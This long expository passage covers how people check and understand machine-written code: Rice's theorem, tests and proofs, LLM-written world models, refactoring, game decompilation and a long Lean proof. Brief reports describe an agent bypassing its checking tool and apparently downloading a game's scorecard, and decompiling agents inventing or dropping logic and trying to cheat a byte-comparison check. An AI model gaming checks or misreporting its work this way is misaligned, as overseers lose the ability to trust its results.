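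In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arranged black and white squares so that the ant's path calculates the result of any logic circuit. With an infinite starting pattern that has a finite description, the ant can carry out any computation, so some questions about its path have no general method of solution. Whether this is also true for finite starting patterns is unknown. If the ant always ends up on a highway from such patterns, a computer can answer every question about its path by running the ant until the highway appears.

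People can still prove some things about the ant without being able to predict its path. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that it eventually leaves any finite region. Etse (2026) shows in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* that the same pattern of colours never occurs twice while the ant stays inside a region. A region of d squares has 2 to the power of d patterns, so the ant must leave within that many steps. For a nine-by-nine board, this limit is about 2.4 × 10^24 steps, but a separate argument for square boards lowers it to 3,628,800. These limits don't predict where the ant will go, but they hold for every starting pattern.

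### What Rice's theorem rules out

The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general limit in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it returns the square of every number, rather than how it is written. If such a property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to programs in any language that can express every possible computation, as Python and most other general languages can.

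The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for programs that square numbers. Given any program `a` and input `i`, one could write this:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n × n
```

`t` squares every number if `a` stops on the input `i`, and never returns anything if `a` runs forever. Running the checker on `t` would therefore reveal whether `a` stops, but Turing showed that no program can determine this in general. A similar argument works for any other non-trivial property, including whether two programs do the same thing.

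The theorem is about behaviour and applies to all programs, however well written, so good names and clean structure cannot get around it. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle questions about particular programs. For example, the argument about c12's six useless branches proved in a few lines that c12 never chooses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 left.

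The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and it doesn't cover languages that can't express every computation, such as one in which every program is certain to stop. Many learned programs are written in such restricted languages, but the version of Lisp in which DreamCoder invented `map` isn't one of them, because its primitive `Y` lets functions call themselves without limit.

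The theorem also doesn't explain why c14 is hard to understand. Each of its decisions takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a computer can always find out how many bins it will use for a finite number of items. The difficulty is the number of cases. For c12, the score of a bin depends only on its room and the item's size, and a computer could check all 12,231 possible combinations in a moment. But the number of bins needed for 500 items depends on the whole series, and there are 81⁵⁰⁰ possible series, which could all be checked in principle but not in practice.

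### Tests, type checks and proofs

People rely on plenty of software they have never read. They can do so because there are ways to check a program's behaviour without understanding all of its code, though each covers only the behaviour that someone chose to check.

Testing is the simplest way to predict a program's behaviour without understanding its code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested their evolved bin-packing rules on new series of items and compared the number of bins used with a lower bound. For 100,000 items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, the evolved rule used only 0.03% more bins than the bound, while BestFit used 3.79% more. Someone who wanted to pack such items could have trusted the result without knowing why the rule worked.

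The earlier tests were sound but covered only one distribution. Sim and colleagues then ran c12, c14 and eight other rules on 6,064 problems from twelve collections with different item sizes and bins. BestFit came first, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower limit. c14 came last, at 113.21% above the limit, or more than twice as many bins. It was the worst rule on every collection, even one with bins of capacity 100 and items from another Weibull distribution.

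c12 did much better and came second overall. Its code makes this unsurprising. Many of the collections have bins of 1,000 or more, and compared with such bins, gaps of 7 and 21 are tiny. Nearly every bin with enough room would have more than 21 left, so c12 mostly acts like FirstFit, a rule that works reasonably well almost everywhere. A reader of c12 could have predicted this before any test, whereas c14's formula gives no comparable warning.

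A type check covers every input but verifies a much weaker property, for instance that a function takes a number and a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. c12 and c14 both pass this check, as does a function that gives every bin a score of zero, which amounts to FirstFit because ties go to the first bin. Type checkers avoid Rice's limit by examining the text of a program and rejecting anything they cannot verify, including some programs that would have worked.

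A formal proof can establish a much more specific property for all inputs. The fixed part of the packing program considers only bins with enough room, so it is easy to prove that no evolved rule will overfill a bin. The guarantee comes from the program around the rule, since c12 by itself would give its highest score to a bin that is too small, where `room - item` is negative and therefore less than 2. One practical advantage of a skeleton written by people is that they can build the most important guarantees into the part they understand.

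Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention a related advantage of code, which is that it is easier to verify than a neural network. Checking that a neural network meets its specification is notoriously hard. People can often break a proof about code into steps that follow the program's structure, although verifying code can still be difficult.

A recent example from mathematics shows how wide the gap between proving a result and understanding it can be. The programmer Dan Abramov, who calls himself a beginner in mathematics, spent a month working with AI models on a conjecture that John Conway had posed about 50 years earlier. It concerns omnific integers, the whole numbers of a system that also contains infinitely large numbers. The conjecture is that if two products of omnific integers, ab and cd, are equal, then there are omnific integers e, f, g and h such that a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d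 = fh. With ordinary numbers, 6 × 10 = 4 × 15 splits this way with e = 2, f = 3, g = 2 and h = 5. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes the resulting proof, which is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Because the proof passed these checks, Abramov had good reason to believe it was correct without having to understand it. But people who knew the field still had to read the statement at the top and confirm that it was the one Conway had meant. They also had to trust the small core program that does Lean's checking. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) reports on another AI proof, which settled a century-old problem, and asks whether anyone will ever understand it.

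A mathematical conjecture is usually stated before anyone proves it, but someone has to write the specification for a learned program, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, a sorting program should return a list in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, it is easy to state and prove that a packing rule never overfills a bin, but this is also true of a rule that puts every item in its own bin.

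Reading code can suggest what to test. Someone who understands c12 knows that it does not leave gaps of 8 to 21, and can test what happens when many items are small enough to fill those gaps. A reader with only c14's three lines has few such clues, and would probably have to try many kinds of data, as Sim and colleagues did.

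## World models written as code by language models

An agent that plans ahead, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses a world model to predict what each of its possible actions would lead to. Most world models are neural networks, but since 2024 several groups have had language models write them as ordinary code, usually in Python. These code world models are probably the closest so far to the inspectable model of the world that some AI safety researchers hope for, although they mostly model games and simulated robots.

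### The repair loop

The agent first records each action it takes, along with the states before and after it. A language model reads some of these records and writes a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The system then runs this function on the records and sends any wrong predictions back to the language model, which repairs the code. The loop ends when the function reproduces every record or the budget runs out. A planner can then use the function to simulate sequences of actions and pick one that reaches the goal.

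For a simple game on a grid with walls, one key and one door, a transition function might look like this:

```
MOVES = {"left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0),
         "up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1)}

def step(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    target = (state["x"] + dx, state["y"] + dy)
    if target in state["walls"]:
        return new
    if target == state["door"] and not state["has_key"]:
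        return new
    new["x"], new["y"] = target
    if target == state["key"]:
        new["has_key"] = True
    return new
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can see that walls always stop the player and that the door stops only a player without the key. Language models tend to choose descriptive names like `has_key` without being told to, so these programs rarely contain uninformative names like `fn_42`.

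Suppose the first draft lacked the two lines about the door. A player at (3, 2) without the key tries to move right into the door at (4, 2) and stays put, but the draft predicts that the player will be at (4, 2). The language model could repair the draft with the rule above, or with a special case:

```
if target == (4, 2):
    return new
```

Both repairs fit every record so far. They differ only after the player has picked up the key, when the special case still blocks the door. Running the code on old records can't show which repair is right, but a person who reads both repairs can easily guess.

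Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish systems in which a language model predicts the next state itself from systems in which it writes a program that does so. In the second kind, the language model has no further role once the code is finished. Only the second kind gives people a program to read. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, found that their programs ran ten thousand to a million times faster than a language model making the same predictions.

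The term "code world model" can be confusing because in 2025 Meta gave the name CWM to something quite different, a neural network that models code. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), Meta's CWM is a language model with 32 billion parameters that scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Chen, Lin and Zhang explain in *Code World Model* (2026) that Meta trained it partly on execution traces, which record what Python programs do as they run, so that it would learn to simulate them. Its knowledge is stored in its weights and can't be read as a program.

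### One program for the whole environment

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) described one of the first systems of this kind. WorldCoder learns a single Python program by interacting with grid games and planning tasks. The program must fit what the agent has observed and must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find some way to earn a reward. This encourages the agent to explore, but it also means that some rules may be guesses that no observation supports, and a reader may not be able to tell which ones. When the agent moves to a related environment, it edits its old program, so someone who already knows that program has less to read.

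Dainese and colleagues developed the idea independently at about the same time. Their method, GIF-MCTS, starts from a description of the environment in words and a few recorded runs, ten for most environments. The language model can generate new lines, improve a program that made a wrong prediction, or fix one that crashes. A tree search decides which program to work on next, favouring those that have done well while still trying others. The result is a single Python class whose `step` function returns the next state, the reward, and whether the episode is over. Each prediction earns a third of a point for each of these that is correct:

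```
accuracy = average over all records of
    (state correct + reward correct + ending correct) / 3
```

Dainese and colleagues tested the method on 18 environments, from classic control problems to simulated robots. A program that never predicts the next state correctly can still score 67% for accuracy, though they count a program as fully correct only if it reproduces every record. They call code interpretable, but their accuracy score doesn't measure interpretability.

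Both designs produce one program, without numerical weights, that a person can read from top to bottom. Both assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Hundreds of small experts

A single program becomes harder to find as the environment grows more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs instead. They call these programs experts, and each describes one regularity. One of their examples, for a video game, amounts to:

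```
if the action is LEFT and the player is on a platform:
    the player's horizontal velocity is -2
```

Another expert might predict that the player dies on touching a skull. An expert has no influence on anything it doesn't mention. Where several experts predict the same quantity, the system multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of the expert's weight:

```
P(next value) ∝ P1(next value)^w1 × P2(next value)^w2 × ...
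```

Suppose one expert assigns a probability of 90% to a velocity of −2 and 10% to a velocity of 0, and another assigns 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the two velocities are equally likely. If the first expert has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, raising each probability to its expert's weight and multiplying gives 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for −2 and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 for 0, which normalize to 90% and 10%. The system adjusts the weights until the combined predictions fit the records as well as possible, and removes experts whose weights are close to zero.

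Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross platforms and ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. PoE-World received less than a minute of recorded play for each game, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. It was the only method in the comparison to reach the key. A standard neural method did not reach it even after 20 million steps. With that much training, however, the neural method won at Pong, where PoE-World lost by about 12 points.

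The PoE-World paper also tested WorldCoder on the same games. For Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 lines, whereas PoE-World's model had more than 4,000. The short program was easier to read but wrong about the basic rules. It let the player fly freely around the screen and included an ability to fire bullets that the game doesn't have. Someone who had briefly watched the game could have spotted the bullet error in a program that short. The long model was right about platforms and ladders. On random frames, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

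Even 31% accuracy on single steps was enough for some successful plans, partly because PoE-World also learns hard constraints, which rule out physically impossible scenes. Removing these constraints reduced successful plans from five to two out of nine but lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. So single-step accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how useful a model is for planning.

### Laws learned in one life

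PoE-World's developers wrote more than 30 specialised prompts for its games. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system designed to need less human help. It learns from a single run of a survival game, without a goal or a reward. The game is a version of Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies, and many events are partly random. OneLife explores with a language model, which survives for about 400 steps, compared with about 100 for an agent that acts at random.

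OneLife then goes through the run and has a language model write a small law for each change it finds. Every law has a condition and an effect. Here is one of them in plain words:

```
CraftStonePickaxe
    condition: the action is "Make Stone Pickaxe", and the player
               has at least 1 wood and 1 stone
    effect:    1 wood less, 1 stone less, 1 stone pickaxe more
```

This code is very easy to read. A reader who knows Crafter will also notice that it leaves out the need for a nearby crafting table when making the pickaxe. Much of the readability comes from the people who prepared the game. They gave the state clearly named fields such as `player.inventory.wood_pickaxe` and supplied helper functions such as `get_target_tile`, and the language model used both in its laws.

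However, individual laws can be misleading. `SkeletonIdleLaw` predicts that skeletons stay where they are, while `SkeletonRandomMovementLaw` predicts that they may move a step in any direction. Both apply in every situation, and OneLife gives each a weight and combines them as PoE-World combines its experts. A reader who finds only the first law will expect skeletons never to move. To predict what happens to a skeleton, a reader has to find every law about its position, check which conditions hold, and combine the results using the weights, whereas in a single program it would be enough to follow one function.

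The laws also don't predict very well yet. Khan and colleagues gave OneLife 7 to 11 candidate next states, of which only the true one was possible under the rules. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 10.8% when the researchers fitted the same laws' weights with PoE-World's method. WorldCoder, which predicts a single outcome with certainty, never ranked it first. OneLife did choose the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one, the agent could fight two zombies immediately or make a sword first. Making the sword raised damage per second from 1.0 to 2.0 in the real game, but the model predicted a much smaller increase, from 1.67 to 2.03.

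Dividing a model into small laws makes each piece easier to understand and makes large models possible. It is not known whether it also makes the whole model easier to understand. Piriyakulkij and colleagues and Khan and colleagues measured accuracy and success at planning, but neither group tested understanding with human readers.

### Rule books and unfamiliar games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn game rules into simulators written as code, which needs no fitted weights to express such rules. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the program has separate functions for the effects of moves, the legal moves, what players can observe, the rewards, and the end of the game. These divisions and their names come from the ordinary vocabulary of games, so a reader with the rule book can check the code against it part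 by part.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small turn-based games that come with no instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Rodionov gave a coding agent three nearly empty Python files to fill in as it plays: one for the rules of the game, one for reading and drawing its state, and one for the planner. One tool checks that the code reproduces every earlier observation. Another carries out a plan in the real game and stops as soon as an observation differs from the prediction.

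The system also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. Rodionov describes this as a practical substitute for a preference for short descriptions, since the system never calculates a description length. The simplification should also make the code easier to read, because it targets repairs like `if target == (4, 2)`, but Rodionov measures only game scores.

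With GPT-5.5, the agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41.29%. Two months earlier, leading AI systems had scored below 1%. But results varied a lot. In one game, the agent solved four of six levels with GPT-5.4 and none with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

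Rodionov used only the public games and notes that only the private ones can directly test how well the approach generalises. ARC-AGI-3 scores agents only on how efficiently they play, so an agent can do well without producing a readable model.

A readable model also doesn't necessarily reveal everything an agent will do. Rodionov's agent could send moves directly to the game, bypassing the tool that checks its predictions, although its instructions told it to use the tool. During one run of an earlier version with internet access, the agent seems to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game it was playing, which its code for the rules of the game would not have shown.

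### Worlds described in text

In many text-based environments, the agent never sees the full state. The description of a kitchen may mention a closed drawer but not what is in it. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, also published in May, handled this by having the program keep a belief, its best current account of the hidden state. Every program has the same five functions:

| Function | What it does |
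|---|---|
| `parse_observation` | extracts facts from a text |
| `init_belief` | creates an empty belief |
| `correct_belief` | updates the belief after an observation |
| `predict_belief` | changes the belief to reflect an action |
| `readout_observation` | writes the expected text |

Because the interface is fixed, a reader can find the rules of the world in `predict_belief` without reading the code that handles wording. The repair loop also helps keep memorised cases out of the program. Each repair prompt shows the language model up to 16 wrong predictions with the correct answers, but PatchWorld accepts the new program only if it does better on runs that the language model did not use to write it.

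Across seven environments, an agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. This was the best result of any code-based method in the comparison, and about as good as looking ahead with a language model. Bai and colleagues also tried a variant that stores the exact text for situations it has seen. Its predicted texts were closer to the real ones, but the agent made worse decisions with it.

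The two measures can diverge because most of a text may be irrelevant to the choice. If opening either of two drawers produces the same long description except for the word "apple", a program can predict nearly every word correctly and still not help the agent choose the drawer with the apple. The remembered texts are also less informative for a reader because, like the lookup program that stores its examples, they record what happened in particular cases but not why.

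### A block treated as a circle

Physical movement is harder to write as code, because a program can have the right form and the wrong numbers, or the reverse. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, July 2026) treats form and numbers separately. A language model writes six programs, each with a different idea of how the world works and at most 12 named constants. An ordinary numerical method then fits the constants to the records, and the system keeps the program with the smallest error on new data.

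One task was to control a robot arm with two links. In the best programs, the lines that matter look like this, with clearer names:

```
finger_x = base_x + link1 * cos(shoulder) + link2 * cos(shoulder + elbow)
finger_y = base_y + link1 * sin(shoulder) + link2 * sin(shoulder + elbow)
```

The position of the fingertip follows from the two angles and the lengths of the links, and the fitted lengths were within 3% of the true ones. Bai and Xiong also rebuilt six earlier methods, including WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS, PoE-World and PatchWorld, with smaller budgets than some of them originally had. The programs these methods produced moved the fingertip directly, as if it weren't attached to an arm. None of the 17 that loaded contained a sine or cosine, so a text search would have revealed the mistake.

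One language model wrote a program that it labelled a "two-link arm" but that treated the arm's joint angles as a position. The data may have contributed to this mistake, because the records store the shoulder and elbow angles as `arm.x` and `arm.y`, which look like coordinates. Names borrowed from ordinary language help only if the language model has understood what they refer to.

PushT is a harder task, in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. Programs written in a single step succeeded only 12.8% of the time. Bai and Xiong then asked for a contact solver, a piece of code that calculates how an object moves when something pushes it. Without tests to guide it, the language model produced a solver with two basic mistakes, which amount to something like this:

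```
touching = distance(pusher, block_origin) < radius
turn     = torque(push, measured_from = block_origin)
```

The first line replaces the T with a circle that also covers the empty corners beside the stem, so the program predicts that the block will move when the pusher is only passing through a corner. A freely sliding object turns about its centre of mass, but the second line turns the block about its origin, which is just the point from which the program measures the block. In PushT, the origin lies on the edge of the T's crossbar. A push through the centre of mass should move the block without turning it, but this code would usually turn it too. Someone who knows some mechanics can easily see both mistakes in the code, whereas the weights of a neural world model contain no line that corresponds to such a mistake.

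In practice, tests played a larger part than reading. Bai and Xiong ran the solvers on simple made-up scenes and checked, for example, that objects never overlapped. Seven such tests were enough to eliminate the circle, but the solvers still turned objects about the wrong point. They also ignored a push if the centre of the pusher was already inside the block's outline. Bai and Xiong found both errors while investigating poor results on PushT, and added a test for each.

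| Program for PushT | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Solver passes 7 of 9 tests | 53.1% |
| Solver passes all 9 tests | 83.1% |
| The same, with the pusher's own motion worked out from the records | 92.3% |
| Program written by a person | 96.4% |
| True simulator | 96.8% |

Over all four tasks, the full method averaged 91.8%, compared with 96.2% for the true simulators. Bai and Xiong measured errors and success rates but did not ask people to read the programs, though several of their cases show where reading could add information. Two programs for the robot arm used the same law with almost the same constants, but only one stopped the elbow at its limit of about 2.8 radians. Their errors on new data were nearly identical because the recorded movements seldom reached that limit, but a person comparing the two programs would see the missing limit immediately. In planning, the program without the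 limit let the planner request positions that the arm can't reach. Removing the limit from the better program reduced its success rate to 82.8%.

Reading a program can't make up for missing evidence, though. In another task, an agent has to go through a door in a wall, but only 21 of 892 recorded steps touched the wall. In a test, 43 of 48 candidate programs sent the agent straight through the wall. The other five did not model the wall either. One left the agent where it was, and four moved it toward the goal whatever the action. Two of the 48 candidates were labelled as modelling obstacles, but they treated the door as the barrier and so blocked the only way through.

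Fitted constants can also hide a wrong law. In an earlier experiment on PushT, the programs described the pusher's motion incorrectly, and the fitting method compensated by adjusting other numbers. One program had a friction of −0.13, which is physically impossible, and the block's mass shrank to 0.0003. Readers who know what friction is can tell from such a number that something is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Correcting the mistake alone may not help. These programs succeeded 80% of the time on average, but success fell to 52% when Bai and Xiong replaced only the faulty description of the pusher with the correct one, because the other constants still compensated for the old error.

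## Refactoring and decompiling machine-written code

Systems that search for working programs have little reason to write clear ones. One way to deal with this is to let the machine write whatever works and rewrite the result for people afterwards. The mathematicians who turned AlphaEvolve's long program into a rule about reversed binary digits did this by hand, and it took them several days. Language models can now do much of the work. Programmers call it refactoring if the new version changes the structure of the code but not its behaviour, and decompiling if they start from machine code or another form without readable source. A full rewrite has five steps:

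| Step | Aim | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recover structure | turn jumps and repeated lines into loops and conditions | inventing logic or leaving some out |
| Split into functions | give each part of the job its own function | following repeated code instead of ideas |
| Name | tell readers what each part does | describing something the code doesn't do |
| Document | explain purposes and limits | recording an intention that the code doesn't carry out |
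| Test equivalence | confirm that the behaviour is unchanged | missing the inputs on which the versions differ |

Recovering structure and splitting code into functions can change what a program does, and a good equivalence test will detect such changes. Naming and documenting code normally don't change its behaviour, so the same test will pass even if the names are wrong. For example, it would not have detected any of the false names that AutoDoc gave to LILO's functions.

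"Unchanged behaviour" also needs a definition. Merging the six useless branches of the packing rule c12 changes some of the scores c12 returns but none of the program's choices, so it refactors the program but not c12 itself. Replacing c12 with the two-threshold version isn't a refactoring of either, because it sometimes changes the choices too.

Because of Rice's theorem, no single equivalence check works for all programs, so people choose one that suits the case, such as comparing compiled code, running tests or proving that the programs are equivalent.

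### Source code that compiles to the same bytes

A compiler translates source code into machine code, discarding the comments and usually the names. In matching decompilation, people rebuild source code that must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program, using the same compiler and settings. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, gives an example from the racing game Snowboard Kids 2. Eleven machine instructions become a short function in C, shown here with shorter names:

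```
void func_800B0858(short *value) {
    if (*value < 4)
        func_80057564(4);
    else
        func_80057564(*value);
}
```

The function passes a number to another function, raising anything below 4 to 4. Its name comes from its address in memory and is as uninformative as `fn_42`. As Lewis notes, the matching bytes don't show why the minimum is 4 or what the function is for. The code would still match if someone renamed the function `limit_speed` or `choose_music`.

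If the rebuilt source code compiles to the same instructions as the original, it behaves the same on every input, bugs included, and nobody has to understand the code to know this. No practical set of tests could show as much. But the check is stricter than necessary, because it also rejects source code that behaves identically but compiles to different instructions. Simplifying the matched code later will often break the match and leave only weaker checks.

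A match is much weaker evidence of clarity. Lewis points out that C code could simply contain the original machine instructions, which would match perfectly without making the program any easier to understand. Some tools find matches by trying many small variations, such as reordering statements, and can produce code that no developer would plausibly have written. Lewis also expects a good match to have simple control flow and sensible data structures, which the byte comparison doesn't test.

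### Games rebuilt by AI agents

In 2025, Lewis thought agents were useful assistants but could not get far by themselves. By October 2026, projects to rebuild GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo had all reached major milestones with help from AI. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives three reasons for this progress: volunteers had already spent years on many of these games, the tools had improved, and an agent can run the byte comparison repeatedly without needing a person to check the results.

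Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) shows what can happen without such a check. Heumann had AI agents decompile a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). In the first month, three agents rewrote the game in C++ while a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of it, and the game started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

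Heumann writes that the code was "extremely readable" but wrong. The agents had used incorrect types, invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple global variables with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let many of these changes through because it accepted the justifications in the other agents' comments without comparing the code with the original.

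Heumann concluded that nobody had properly defined what counted as correct, and added an automatic comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat this check. In the end, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. The remaining 16% may or may not behave correctly, since a failed match could mean either a harmless difference or a mistake.

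On 15 October 2026, the website decomp.dev announced that it was closing. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site dated from 2024 and the closure ended its public index of projects, whose progress bars had helped to motivate volunteers. The site's administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). People were taking over half-finished projects, completing them with AI and contributing little to the originals. Encounter also complained that the progress figures had become a "hollow numbers game", but acknowledged that AI can speed up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code.

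A high percentage of matching code doesn't mean that anyone has worked out what the code is for. None of these accounts describes testing whether other people could understand the rebuilt games' code, so the evidence that it is readable is mostly the impressions of the people who worked on it.

### Refactoring without an answer key

Refactored code usually compiles to different instructions, so comparing bytes is little help in checking that it behaves the same. Martin Fowler's standard catalogue lists 61 types of refactoring, such as renaming a variable or moving part of a long function into a new one. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested two language models on Fowler's examples. DeepSeek-V3 was completely successful on 48 types and GPT-4o-mini on 14. GPT-4o-mini was better at keeping the code's behaviour unchanged when given precise rules than when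 given step-by-step instructions written for people. But the models often produced simpler code when given only a general goal and left to choose the changes.

Earlier results that Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues summarise vary just as much. In 2023, GPT-3.5 refactored about 96% of a set of short Python programs. Among those whose behaviour stayed the same, the number of lines fell by 26% on average and complexity by 17%. In a 2024 study of extracting new functions from existing ones, however, up to 76% of the language models' suggestions were wrong. These models are old, and current ones probably do better.

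The usual measure in such studies is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. It is a doubtful measure of readability, because the packing rule c12 has eleven paths and the much more obscure c14 has one. A refactoring tool that minimized only this number would select c14.

Refactoring one file can also cause trouble in others. Suppose that a language model splits up a long function and adds a parameter to it along the way. The file looks tidier, but code elsewhere still calls the function in the old way and stops working. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, looked for such effects in 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects. Five language-model setups produced 1,455 complete refactorings, and automatic tools examined each one:

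| Result of the automatic checks | Refactorings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently changed the behaviour | 290 | 19.9% |
| Broke at least one caller | 106 | 7.3% |
| High risk because of changed interfaces or dependencies | 1,365 | 93.8% |
| Low risk | 8 | 0.5% |

The categories overlap, and the 93.8% is not a failure rate. Targeted tests gave a clear result for only 65 of the refactorings, fewer than one in twenty. Of these, 60 passed, including 50 that the tools had rated as high risk. The rating is evidently very cautious, but the true failure rate is unknown because so few tests were conclusive. Dividing the work among several cooperating agents did not significantly change the main risks.

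Another kind of refactoring replaces unfamiliar code with a function that many programmers already know. In *Prefactory*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) give the example of replacing a loop that sorts numbers into ranges with a call to `histogram`, a function in a popular Python library. Unlike library learning, which invents functions for recurring code, this refactoring finds an existing function with an established name and documentation.

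Prefactory located 56 of 100 functions that developers had once rewritten in this way, and produced 40 rewrites that passed its tests. It runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs, usually more than ten, and then runs the project's own tests. Bouzenia and Pradel describe passing these tests as evidence that the two versions are equivalent, but not proof. For instance, if someone replaced LILO's list of five lowercase vowels with a standard function that also accepts capitals, every test on lowercase words would pass, and only a word with a capital vowel, such as "Apple", would reveal the difference.

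### From chip drawings to programs

ReLay, built by Chu and colleagues, turns analog chip layouts into Python code. It can restructure its programs freely because it checks each program's output rather than its compiled form. The output must match the original layout file byte for byte. The program takes no input, so a single run is a complete test.

ReLay starts with functions that draw standard devices. To find the call that would draw a particular transistor, it treats the position and sizes as unknowns and solves equations for them. In a much simplified case, a function might put the left edge of a device at x and the right edge at x + 2w, where w is a width. If the edges in the layout are at 3 and 11, then:

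```
x      = 3
x + 2w = 11     so w = 4
```

If the equations contradict each other, that function cannot have drawn the device. Once ReLay has a call for every device and wire, those calls make up the flat program. Rewriting the flat program with loops, library functions and the usual names of familiar circuits reduced the median program to 26% of its flat size, and the count of numbers in the code from 1,180 to 124.

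To keep the library readable, a function can have at most eight parameters and must appear in programs from at least three independent design groups, so that it reflects common practice rather than one group's habits. Of the 133 layouts that Chu and colleagues had set aside, ReLay recovered 107 exactly, and learned functions made up 53 to 66% of the layout-building calls. Nearly all the failures involved layouts with something the library could not express. In those cases ReLay rejected the result rather than accept a program that draws something slightly different.

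The circuit names in these programs are also more reliable than AutoDoc's. ReLay uses a name only where the layout satisfies a rule for that circuit, based on the types, sizes, positions and connections of its devices. A machine can therefore check whether a name is correct, but only because people defined the concept beforehand.

The exact check doesn't show whether ReLay has recovered the designer's reasons. Suppose that a transistor has a width of 5 and its neighbour is at position 10. Either of these lines would draw the neighbour in the right place:

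```
position = 10
position = 2 * width
```

If an engineer changes the width to 6, the neighbour stays at 10 in one version and moves to 12 in the other. For groups of repeated units, ReLay picks the relation that describes all of them with the least code. This is a sensible guess about what the designer intended, but the finished drawing doesn't show whether it is right.

Chu and colleagues tested the library with language models rather than engineers. Using ReLay, three leading models designed new layouts at 64 to 77% lower cost than when they drew shapes directly, and they completed about as many tasks. The functions are therefore usable, at least by language models that have their documentation.

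### Two versions of a very long proof

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 175,187 files. Only one file contained comments, as Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library. Two tools confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. One of them, con-leche, has itself been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this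 kind of assurance became more urgent in 2026, after powerful AI models began finding bugs in proof checkers.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Even a rough map of the proof is uncertain. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by pengowray, is an interactive chart of all the files. A language model labelled 746 directories for it, and a separate classifier predicted each file's field of mathematics. The classifier agreed with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time.

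Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay, this removed at most about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. The final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof, but it depends on most of the rest, much of which is established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. The proof was long because of how it built this background theory, so shortening it required rewriting that theory.

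On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions:

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 792 |

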